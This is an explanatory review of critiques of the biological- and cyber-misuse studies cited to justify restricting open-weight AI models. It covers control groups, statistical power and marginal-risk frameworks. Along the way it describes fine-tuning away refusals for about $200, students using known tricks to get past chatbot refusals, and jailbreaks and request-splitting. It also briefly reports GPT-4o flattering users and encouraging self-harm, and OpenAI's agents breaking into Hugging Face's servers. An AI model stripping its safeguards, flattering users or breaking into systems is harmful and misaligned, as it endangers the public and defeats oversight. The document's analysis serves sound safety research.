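# Academic critiques of the misuse studies used to argue for restricting open-weight AI models

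## What is being argued about, and what terms does the argument use?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that store what a model learned during training. Meta's Llama 4 and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, are open-weight models. Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor and refuse requests.

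Since 2023, researchers have published studies claiming that models with freely downloadable weights could help people carry out biological or cyber attacks. Advocates of tighter rules have cited these studies as grounds for restricting the release of weights. Academics and other critics replied that many of the studies had no comparison group, tested few people, or measured something other than the ability to cause harm. Much of the dispute is therefore about experimental design, and most of its terms come from that field.

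### Open weights, closed weights and safeguards

Dividing models into open and closed is a simplification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access, from models that a company keeps entirely private to models released with their weights, training data and code. Most models called "open source" fall between these extremes, because their developers publish the weights but not the data or training code. For arguments about misuse, the important distinction is whether the weights are public.

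Developers of closed models train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, monitor for abuse and close abusers' accounts. Most of these safeguards depend on the model running on the developer's computers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone who holds the weights can switch off an external filter. Trained refusals are harder to escape because they are part of the weights, but fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can remove them, which worries supporters of restrictions. Supporters of open weights value fine-tuning because it also lets developers adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking.

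A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old version. OpenAI could not do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month according to Casper and colleagues. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but it cannot delete the copies people have already saved.

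Use of the weights is also hard to monitor, though not quite impossible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers by default do not see what people do with a downloaded model. It adds that companies that rent out ready-to-use copies know which models they host, and could cooperate with the developer on some monitoring.

Neither side disputes these facts. Kapoor and colleagues, whose paper is a leading critique of the misuse studies, explicitly call open release irreversible. So does *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses much the same wording. Four of the 2024 critics (Rishi Bommasani,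 Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and Peter Henderson) co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues with Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who have warned for years of catastrophic risks from AI. The two sides disagree about how much irreversibility matters, which depends on how dangerous the released model is.

### The argument for restriction as a chain

The misuse argument for restricting open-weight models depends on four claims, each of which requires a different kind of evidence. The claims are that the model has dangerous knowledge, that someone can remove the safeguards that keep it from sharing that knowledge, that using the model gives people an ability they would otherwise lack, and that this ability leads to harm.

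| Link in the chain | Studies that test it | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model has dangerous knowledge | Automated question sets and tasks; red-team exercises, in which people play attackers | Whether a person could use the answers, or find them elsewhere |
| Safeguards can be removed | Tampering tests, in which researchers modify the model and test it again | Whether the unlocked answers are any good |
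| A person gains ability | Controlled trials comparing people with and without the model, on paper or in a laboratory | Whether success at the test task carries over to a real attack |
| The ability leads to harm | No direct experiment; records of incidents and models of how attacks unfold | How far past cases and modelled attacks apply to new models and new attackers |

One link can hold without the next. A model might recite a virology textbook perfectly and, once modified, do so for anyone who asks, but still tell a student nothing they couldn't find in a library. Kapoor and colleagues argue that in biology much of the information is already public, and that access to information may not be the main obstacle to an attack.

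Automated tests are inexpensive and repeatable. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes one in which a model answers 322 questions that virologists with doctorates wrote about problems in laboratory work. Zhang notes, however, that such tests capture little of the back-and-forth between a person and a model over a long project.

Red-team exercises are the easiest to misread. They show what a skilled and persistent tester can draw out of a model, which is evidence about its knowledge and sometimes its safeguards, but readers often take them as evidence that people gain ability. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a group of Amazon researchers and outside specialists on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, treat red-teaming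 as a source of existence proofs. They argue that it cannot on its own establish that a model helps non-experts as a group more than public tools do.

Nobody can test the last link directly, so analysts break it into stages. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a specialised biological model, uses a "biorisk chain" of seven steps, from forming the intention to attack through designing and building an agent to releasing it. An attacker has to complete all seven, so critics of the misuse studies can argue that help with one step does nothing for a person who is stuck at another. But the ESM3 paper draws on a 2020 analysis by Sandberg and Nelson to argue that easing several steps at once raises the chance of completing the whole chain.

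Simple arithmetic shows why both points are right. Suppose, for illustration, that the seven steps are independent and that an attacker has a 50 percent chance at each. The chance of completing all seven is 0.5 to the seventh power, or about 0.8 percent. If a model raises the odds at four of the steps to 75 percent, the overall chance rises fivefold, to about 4 percent. But if the attacker has no chance at one of the remaining steps, say because he cannot obtain the starting material, the overall chance is zero however good the model is. Much of the disagreement about biological risk is over whether the people in question face such near-impossible steps, and whether AI can help with them.

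### How to tell whether a model helps anyone

The critics focus mostly on the third link, and a harmless example can explain their terms. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot helps novices repair a lawnmower engine. She gives the chatbot to 50 people with no mechanical training, and 25 of them get the engine running. She can't yet tell whether the chatbot helped, because the same people might have done as well with repair manuals and online videos.

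The baseline is what they could do without the chatbot. To measure it, she needs a control group of 50 similar novices with the same engine, time limit and internet access, but no chatbot. She assigns people to the two groups at random, so that the handier people do not end up mostly in one group. If 15 people in the control group succeed, the success rates are 50 percent with the chatbot and 30 percent without it. The uplift is the difference, 20 percentage points.

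Gupta and colleagues define uplift for weapons as how much a model increases a non-expert's ability beyond what public tools alone allow. Others use the word less carefully. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has applied it to gains from one model version to the next, with no human performance involved. Uplift is narrower than marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to what closed models and existing tools already create.

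*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists some of the difficulties of running a fair control group. Search engines now build AI into their results, so a control group with "internet only" may still be getting AI help. Participants can also go home and ask a commercial chatbot. If AI does help, both problems make the gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

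Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the chatbot raises the success rate from 30 to 50 percent. A trial with ten people in each group would reach statistical significance well under one time in five, and a trial with 50 in each group would do so about half the time. By the standard formula, a trial needs roughly 93 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. It needs about 160 at the 0.5 percent threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims. So when a small trial finds no significant difference (a null result), the chatbot may be useless or the trial may have been too small to tell. Supporters of open weights have sometimes treated null results as reassurance.

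Some researchers think statistical power is the wrong standard for certain studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) presents its approach as descriptive, meant to observe how people work with an AI system in the lab, and therefore less strictly bound by the usual rules for sample size. A larger study is still better, other things being equal. Such work can show how a model helps or misleads people, but it is poorly suited to measuring how much.

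Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If the researcher replaces the engine with a multiple-choice quiz about carburettors, the chatbot group may do much better, but this would show only that a chatbot helps people pass quizzes. Asking for a written repair plan is closer to the real task, but a novice can write an excellent plan and still strip the thread on a spark plug. The problem is worse in studies of biological risk, because an ethical study can only use stand-ins for the real task.

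Results also depend on who takes part. An experienced mechanic may gain nothing from the chatbot, and a complete beginner may be unable to follow its advice. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found little agreement about the attacker they assumed. Amazon's policy refers to a person who is not an expert in the subject. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Some of the other policies did not describe an attacker.

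### The restrictions at stake

Six kinds of restriction recur in the debate, and they do not all need equally strong evidence.

A ban on releasing weights, whether for all models or only for those above some level of capability, needs the most justification because it gives up real benefits, including some for defenders. An advocate of a ban ought to be able to defend all four links of the chain. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports one such benefit. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards of closed models wrongly classified the work as an attack. Opponents had accused Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of wanting a ban, but he wrote in July 2026 that his company was not advocating one for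 open weights as a category.

Licensing would require a developer to obtain official permission before building or releasing a powerful model. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, has said Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Liability makes a developer pay for damage that others do with its model. It is hard to decide who is responsible once someone else has modified the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves that question open.

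Mandatory testing requires less existing evidence to justify, because its purpose is to produce more. Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei favours it for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The case for it still depends on the tests measuring the right thing. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who warned Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

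Export controls limit foreigners' access to chips, model weights or services. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's closed models, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). A developer can comply with such an order by closing accounts. Because anyone can download open weights, a similar control on them would amount to a ban on release.

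Limits on dangerous data act on the first link. If a developer keeps hazardous biology out of the training data, the model has less dangerous knowledge for an attacker to unlock. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that such filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge. People who reject every other item on the list can often accept this one, because the weights stay public.

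### Who the critics are

The label "academic critiques" is slightly misleading, because some of the critics work outside universities. Kapoor and colleagues are a group of 25, many of them from universities such as Princeton, Stanford and MIT. Others came from nonprofit organisations or from Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla AI, which build, host or promote open software and models. Specialists in biological weapons have made a different objection. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) disputed headlines suggesting that chatbots put sophisticated biological weapons within anyone's reach.

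In *Propaganda or Science*, a sharp early critique posted on the internet forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that favoured banning powerful open models. The writer concluded that, apart from statements by Anthropic that rested on unpublished data, the citations all led back to a single experiment with no control group.

Both sides include companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, and many of them profit when open models spread. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models. These interests are a reason to read each side's claims carefully, but they are not evidence of whether a given experiment had a control group.

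## What did the 2023 studies on chatbots and pandemics show?

The citations 1a3orn traced led back to a one-hour class exercise at MIT. Soice, Rocha and colleagues reported it in June 2023 in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* ("dual-use" technology can serve good or harmful ends). Emily Soice and Kevin Esvelt, two of the paper's authors, then worked on a hackathon about the same danger, which led to a second study in October.

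### An hour in a classroom

The participants were students and instructors on a course called "Safeguarding the Future" who had no graduate training in the sciences. They formed three groups of three or four, and each group shared one computer. A group could ask GPT-4 up to 25 questions and could also use GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models. The groups had an hour to get the chatbots to guide them through choosing, designing and acquiring something likely to cause a pandemic. Each group then reported what it had found and how hard it had been to get answers.

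The paper relies on the groups' reports, and nobody scored the results. Soice and colleagues acknowledge that they ran a "qualitative classroom exercise", without detailed records or repeated prompts. According to the reports, the chatbots named four viruses that experts already regard as pandemic threats, outlined how scientists obtain such viruses and pointed to published laboratory protocols. Two groups used known tricks to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals at all.

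The authors concluded from this that once scientists credibly identify a virus able to cause a pandemic, language models will put it within reach of many people, including some with little laboratory experience. That condition is important because they did not think any of the four viruses was especially likely to start a pandemic if released on purpose, except one that they considered out of reach for non-scientists. They also accepted that chatbots could not yet reliably lead a non-expert through the whole process, but they attributed this mainly to gaps in public knowledge about viruses rather than the limits of the models. The exercise could not show whether laboratory training was necessary, because nobody did any laboratory work.

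The exercise also had no group working with the internet alone. The students could use search engines on their own devices while they questioned the chatbots, so the chatbot groups' results mix the two sources. They had already heard experts lecture on biological risk, which makes them a little less like the untrained public than the paper's conclusion suggests.

The study is an odd basis for restricting open weights in particular. GPT-4, Bing and Bard were closed models, and their refusals barely slowed the students. Taken at face value, the results were as much a reason to worry about closed chatbots as about open ones. Soice and colleagues seem to have agreed, since none of their main recommendations singled out open models. They wanted outside specialists to evaluate any model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it. They also proposed screening all orders for synthetic DNA and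 removing the most dangerous publications from training data. They preliminarily estimated that these publications made up less than 1 percent of the papers in the biomedical database PubMed.

### A hackathon with two versions of Llama 2

The October study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), was designed to examine what would happen if a developer built a highly capable model with reliable refusals and then published its weights. No such model existed, so the researchers tried to imitate one. They reasoned that even the imperfect refusals of 2023 would stop a user who said he wanted to kill people, so a current model would behave like a future one with near-perfect safeguards if participants made their pretended intentions obvious.

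The team recruited 17 people through professional networks around Boston. Some knew no biology, and others were graduate students in synthetic biology, though not virologists. Participants had one to three hours to find out whether they could obtain an influenza virus from a past pandemic. The team chose a virus to which people today have considerable immunity, so that the exercise would do little harm if details leaked.

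Each participant questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2023. The "Base" version was Meta's own, with its refusals intact. Other developers had fine-tuned the "Spicy" version to answer anything, and the team then trained it further on virology papers. Participants could use either version's answers to frame their next question, and could search the web for papers and other material the chatbots could not supply.

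Base almost always refused openly malicious requests, and Spicy almost always tried to help. The researchers had privately mapped several routes to the virus and listed the key information each step required, and they judged participants' progress by checking the chat logs against this list. No participant collected everything needed for any route, although one came very close. False references and invented facts wasted a lot of the participants' time. All but one participant said Spicy was much more helpful than Base.

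Whenever participants had missed an item, the authors asked Spicy about it themselves, and they report that it could supply the information in every case. They estimate that it could take a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes, but a user who can do that is hardly a novice. The test shows that the model contained the knowledge, which is the first step in the argument, but it provides little evidence of what a beginner would get out of it.

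The hackathon provides much stronger evidence on the second link, the removal of safeguards, because it compared the same model with and without refusals and found a clear difference. Fine-tuning the refusals away had cost about $200, compared with the paper's estimate of $3 million to $6 million to rent enough computing power to train Llama-2-70B. The study had no comparison group for the third link, whether a person gains ability. Every participant had both versions of the model and the web, so their progress might have come from any of them.

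Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information was already online, and said they were not disputing this. They argued that language models simplify technical material and gather it in one place, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. This is plausible, but it is a claim about time and effort, which they could have measured by including a group with only internet access.

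They concluded that releasing future models without restrictions would do more harm than good, but that current models had arguably not reached that point.

### Liability and insurance instead of a ban

Gopal and colleagues proposed a liability law modelled on the one for nuclear power, under which a plant's owner pays for the damage it causes whether or not the owner was at fault. They said that avoiding the spread of weights appears necessary, though not sufficient, to prevent people from using highly capable AI for mass harm, but they did not ask lawmakers to prohibit release.

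Under their scheme, lawmakers would first define a catastrophe by its deaths or economic damage, for example as a fraction of the toll of Covid-19. A developer that released a model's weights, or failed to protect them from thieves and insiders, would then be liable for any foreseeable catastrophe to which the model contributed, whoever carried it out. Lawmakers could cap this liability. Developers would have to insure against it or face severe criminal penalties. Premiums would rise with the model's biological capability, and a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure. The authors thought the European Union's draft AI Act would not hold the original developer liable, because liability would fall on whoever had removed the model's refusals, probably an unknown person.

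In the discussion under *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn called this insurance requirement an effective ban that sounds milder. 1a3orn argued that if governments had required catastrophe insurance from everyone who released open-source software in 1995, almost none of that software would exist. A more sympathetic commenter replied that insurance will be cheap if the risks are low. That depends on whether insurers can tell that the risks are low. Gopal and colleagues expected premiums to fall as evaluation reduced uncertainty, and in 2023 the uncertainty was very large. Their study did little to reduce it because it left out the comparison an insurer would most want.

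### How a policy paper used the evidence

The class exercise entered the policy debate partly through *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a long paper led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Seger and colleagues accepted that open release had so far brought substantial net benefits, but argued that some highly capable models likely to appear in the near future would be too risky to open-source, at least at first. They therefore wanted developers to assess the risks rigorously before release, including what others could do by fine-tuning the model, and to consider alternatives such as releasing it in stages. They also wanted shared standards for releasing the different components of a model, and government oversight where the stakes were high, possibly through liability, licensing or fines.

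Much of this case rests on points unrelated to biology, namely that a release cannot be reversed, that safeguards are easy to remove, and that there are reasons to think openness helps attackers more with AI than with ordinary software. But biological weapons are among the paper's main examples of extreme risk, and 1a3orn checked whether the sources cited for them supported the paper's claims.

1a3orn applied two tests. The principle of substitution requires evidence that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere. The blocker principle requires evidence that missing information is what stops people from making biological weapons. 1a3orn points out that the main obstacle to making atomic bombs is refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

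One of the cited sources, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), is an essay with no experiment. It argues that language models could make misuse easier by giving more people access to existing knowledge. The table lists the main claims that 1a3orn checked.

| Claim by Seger and colleagues | Source they cited | What 1a3orn found |
|---|---|---|
| Models show early ability to aid and automate scientific research | Two papers on AI systems for chemistry | Human experts had built their knowledge into the prompts and tools (17 tools in one case), so the model's own contribution is unclear |
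| GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful biochemical compounds | OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-4 | The document mentions compounds that were publicly available online |
| A tester used GPT-4 to find and order a novel molecule | The same document | The tester had connected GPT-4 to four specialised tools, and the example involved chemicals similar to a cancer drug |
| Tests of Claude 2 found significant potential for biosecurity risks | A blog post by Anthropic and a news report on Dario Amodei's testimony to Congress | Both give conclusions without data, and the blog post calls the effects "likely small today" |
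| Models could make known biological weapons easier for non-experts to access | *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* | The essay leaves open whether models teach such topics better than search engines do |
| Models may reduce the expertise needed for dangerous research | The same essay and Soice and colleagues | The essay itself relies on the class exercise, which had no internet-only group |

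The last two rows show the most serious problem. In their first recommendation, Seger and colleagues again cite the essay and the exercise together to support the possibility that some models could materially assist weapons development. A reader who sees two references will probably assume two independent pieces of evidence, but there was only one experiment. Seger and colleagues do word their claim cautiously, saying that models "may" reduce the expertise required.

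Others were less careful. 1a3orn quotes a Center for AI Safety overview of catastrophic risks that cited the class exercise as evidence that general-purpose chatbots can give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens. The students had not had time to ask for such instructions. Soice and colleagues reported that the chatbots had directed the students to published protocols, which if anything supports the substitution objection.

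1a3orn then turned to the hackathon study, which had appeared partway through the audit, and again complained about the missing comparison. 1a3orn added that the experiment hardly mattered to the paper's conclusion. To argue that future models would make dangerous knowledge too easy to use, Gopal and colleagues needed to defend a forecast, and watching people question Llama 2 did not do that. 1a3orn also rewrote their passage about ease of use to describe Google search instead of language models. The new version reads just as well, but few people would accept it as a reason to outlaw search engines.

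Another complaint was that the revised version of the hackathon paper, dated 1 November 2023, made a claim that readers could not check. Critics of the first version had objected that the team trained Spicy on public virology papers and then blamed the model for what it had learned from them. In the revision, the team says that this training had not appreciably improved the model, but gives no results from testing it before and after the training.

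The audit is right about the missing comparisons in both studies, but it has its own weaknesses. It covers only the biological citations of a single policy paper, which 1a3orn took as representative because AI policy experts had praised it. A commenter pointed out that all four of those experts were co-authors. 1a3orn also says that most of what the students learned is easy to find online, but bases this on a handful of Google searches by one well-informed person, again without a control group.

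### How well the replies hold up

The most common reply was that 1a3orn had attacked a position nobody held. In the audit, 1a3orn describes Seger and colleagues as arguing for a ban on powerful open models, and commenters correctly answered that the paper does not recommend banning existing ones. In a footnote to the first recommendation, Seger and colleagues say they are not claiming that existing models are too risky or making a prediction about the next generation. They claim only that developers should be willing to keep a model closed if the risks outweigh the benefits.

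1a3orn conceded that the audit should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but found the footnote unsatisfying. The writer said that, read literally, it is almost a tautology, since nobody favours releasing a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. It also fits badly with an earlier passage in which Seger and colleagues call it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. The paper does seem inconsistent here. How much this matters depends on the recommendation. The possibility of danger is reason enough to ask developers to assess a model before releasing it, but licensing and fines need firmer support than the biological citations provide.

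One co-author of the policy paper accepted part of the criticism, concerning the quality of the cited literature on biological risk and how strongly the paper had made its case. *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that shared the audit, also agreed that policy papers had been overconfident and called for better experiments.

An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation to which several authors of both studies belonged, offered a different defence. The employee agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increase risk, but wrote that specialists often base their views partly on evidence that would be dangerous to publish, such as a realistic way for a non-expert to obtain a pandemic virus. Critics who look only at published evidence will therefore find the specialists' confidence hard to understand.

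This is a real difficulty, and the employee acknowledged that outsiders cannot correct a researcher who has misread a secret example. 1a3orn answered that organisations seeking laws based on secret information should hold themselves to an unusually high standard, for instance by paying trusted opponents to examine their reasoning. The employee replied that democracies already make laws about nuclear secrets and spying based on what intelligence agencies know.

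Secrecy cannot explain the missing control group. Gopal and colleagues blanked out the items on their checklist but still published a figure showing how many participants had found each one. They could have published the same figure for people who had only a search engine without revealing anything more. One co-author noted that the team might still be able to test such a group afterwards, because the paper had left out most details of the routes. The employee, too, thought that researchers could safely do more thorough evaluations than the hackathon.

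Some commenters argued that weak evidence can still justify action. One of them thought the hackathon, despite its flaws, justified temporary regulation while researchers did better work. 1a3orn doubted that the regulation would be temporary. Another commenter denied that the study was evidence of increased risk at all, and was asked to define evidence. By a common definition, an observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

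By that standard the hackathon is very weak evidence that the model helped. Suppose, for illustration, that participants had an 80 percent chance of making good progress if Llama 2 was a real help and a 70 percent chance if it was not, since they could also search the web. Someone who initially put the chance that the model helped at 50 percent should raise it to about 53 percent after learning that participants made good progress. With an internet-only group for comparison, that person could have learned much more from the same 17 transcripts.

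The most important reply came from the Gopal co-author, who was speaking personally. The co-author agreed that a control group using Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had considered one but decided against it. The co-author also accepted that the paper does not show that current open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts, but thought its main point about future models still held, because a language model is useful as a cheap expert tutor as well as a store of facts. The co-author asked doubters whether they would also bet that language models would have roughly no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons research should be different.

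The challenge is a good reply to anyone who thinks that models will never help. A tool that explains experimental design to a cancer researcher can presumably explain it to someone with worse intentions, and an experiment on Llama 2 could not have shown otherwise. But the argument rests on general expectations about AI, and the hackathon adds little to it. The argument also does not refute the blocker principle. A commenter with a degree in molecular biology thought that most of the barriers were practical, while the co-author believed that a good tutor would help with those too, by answering the questions a beginner in a laboratory asks a senior colleague. Neither study involved laboratory work, so neither could show who was right. The co-author hoped that more rigorous studies, including one then under way at the research organisation RAND, would make the risks clearer.

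1a3orn replied that the tutor argument applies equally to closed models. Most laboratory questions are innocent, and a closed model will answer them for anyone. The co-author thought that identity checks on customers, together with safeguards on closed models, could deal with a significant part of that risk. If so, open weights would add danger mainly where a would-be attacker needs help that a closed model would refuse and that he could not get by rephrasing the question or searching the web.

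## What comparison would show that open weights add risk?

Estimating how often an attacker would be in that position requires comparing what he could do with an open model to what he could do without it. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework for making such comparisons, and they published the final version that July in the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

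They define marginal risk as the additional risk society faces because of open models "relative to pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points". The definition covers only deliberate misuse and leaves the choice of reference point to the analyst.

Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has the data to estimate a model's total risk credibly. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers can often still compare the risk in two situations. European transport regulation already requires such a comparison, since a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says analysts should state the difference in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

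### Six steps, applied to a pandemic virus

The framework draws on threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system, how, and what defences already exist. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework's six steps to the hackathon study by Gopal and colleagues, and graded each as clearly addressed, partly addressed or absent.

First, the analyst defines the threat by stating who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the misuse. Gopal and colleagues clearly describe their attacker as an untrained individual who wants to obtain a virus capable of causing a pandemic. A study of a state weapons programme would need different participants and might well reach a different answer.

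The next step is to estimate the existing risk, meaning the risk without open models. Here, that means estimating how far the same untrained person could get with published papers and a search engine. The hackathon paper does not include this estimate.

The third step covers existing defences. Gopal and colleagues mentioned some obstacles, such as gaps in what scientists know about viruses, the small number of researchers able to assemble an influenza virus, and people's immunity to past strains. They left out controls on raw materials and on benchtop DNA synthesisers (machines that make DNA in an ordinary laboratory) and did not assess how well any defence works, so they received partial credit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists further measures, including screening of DNA orders, networks for detecting outbreaks early and stockpiles of vaccines. These affect the calculation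 because a model's instructions are much less useful to an attacker if a DNA supplier refuses the order.

In the fourth step, the analyst asks what risk open models add. The hackathon paper made no comparison with the internet, as 1a3orn also complained. Kapoor and colleagues also found that it contrasted open models with well-guarded closed ones without examining how people get round the safeguards of closed models, whether with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) or through the fine-tuning that some developers allow.

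The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend against the added risk, since defenders adapt and can use AI themselves. Gopal and colleagues proposed liability and insurance but gave no evidence that either would be feasible or effective, so their study was judged to lack this step. The answer may not favour openness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

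The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues marked this step absent from the hackathon paper too. The paper did not analyse how models would develop, or whether a fine-tuned model could already help someone cause a new kind of pandemic, which would raise the marginal risk. It also did not analyse how far the internet could help the same attacker, which would lower the marginal risk. The mark seems a little harsh, because Gopal and colleagues did explain why they thought Llama 2 could stand in for a future model.

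### How the earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues did the same with one study for each of six other kinds of misuse.

| Kind of misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing emails | Clear | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent |
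| Disinformation | Clear | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Clear |
| Biological weapons | Clear | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Voice-cloning scams | Clear | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Clear |
| Sexual images made without consent | Clear | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Child sexual abuse material | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |

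Almost all of the seven studies described their threats well, but four gave no evidence of marginal risk and four did not examine their assumptions. The biological study left out the most steps.

The disinformation study shows why the missing steps matter. It found that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it did not count the cost of distributing it, such as the cost of running fake accounts and evading moderators. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution probably costs more than writing. If they are right, even a large saving on writing might barely reduce the total cost of a campaign.

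The only study to complete every step, by Thiel and colleagues (2023), examined computer-generated child sexual abuse material. It found that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1 percent of the abuse material on the forums it covered. It linked most of the generated material to Stable Diffusion, a series of open image models, and explained why watermarks and monitoring do little to stop people who hold the weights. The researchers could count images because the harm was already happening. A biological study would struggle to complete every step, however well designed, because there are no AI-assisted pandemics to count.

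Kapoor and colleagues picked one study for each kind of misuse and did not require it to have compared open models with anything, so the grades are also not a survey of the field. For cybersecurity, they picked the policy paper by Seger and colleagues, which discusses malware as one risk among many.

The table assesses the research on open models, so it does not show that the models are safe. Kapoor and colleagues write that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but that it does not demonstrate increased risk on its own. Overall, they find the research "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk". Where they thought they knew enough to judge the risk itself, they called it low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images made without consent. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but it took more skill. Anyone can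 fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, people with no technical skill can then use the result, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop.

The framework can therefore lead to an alarming conclusion, but it led to no conclusion about biology. Five of the authors were less careful in a blog post, where they wrote that the hackathon paper's main recommendation was "to essentially ban open foundation models". They did not mention that Gopal and colleagues had proposed liability and compulsory insurance, or argue, as 1a3orn had, that these measures would amount to a ban.

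### Three comparisons with three answers

Much of the confusion about marginal risk arises because people can choose different reference points. Researchers, developers and campaigners have used at least three, each relevant to a different decision.

Comparing an open model with web search tests whether AI adds anything to what people could already do. If it does, closed models are also a concern, insofar as they answer the same questions. Comparing an open model with a closed one bears most directly on restricting open weights, because it isolates the effect of publishing them. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed model is safer, and want analysts to examine how well its safeguards work. Comparing a new open model with older ones tests whether one more release changes anything, given that nobody can withdraw the earlier models.

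In a hypothetical trial, four groups of beginners attempt a laboratory task that stands in for one stage of a biological attack. The success rate is 20 percent with web search alone, 25 percent with a closed model whose refusals hold, 38 percent with an open model that has been available for a year, and 40 percent with a new open model. The new model adds 20 percentage points over web search, 15 over the closed model and 2 over the older open model.

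A supporter of restrictions can quote the first figure, and the new model's developer can quote the last, without either misreporting the trial. The middle figure, 15 points, is fragile because it would fall to zero if people using the closed model learned a trick that gets past its refusals and 40 percent of them succeeded.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it compared the model with three open-weight models from Chinese developers and with a version of its own closed model, o3, that does not refuse requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave more weight than usual to the change in risk relative to existing technology, because the company could do little once the weights were out. The non-refusing o3 represented what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the model or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts.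 This comparison generously assumes that attackers can get around o3's safeguards, so it makes the closed model look more dangerous than it would be if those safeguards worked.

Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and troubleshooting, and that the leading open models did about as well. By either comparison, its release added almost nothing. But the best models were within five points of the estimated score for human experts. A beginner with a search engine would presumably score well below an expert, so the models could add a lot over web search. Zhang reports no scores for beginners, with or without a model.

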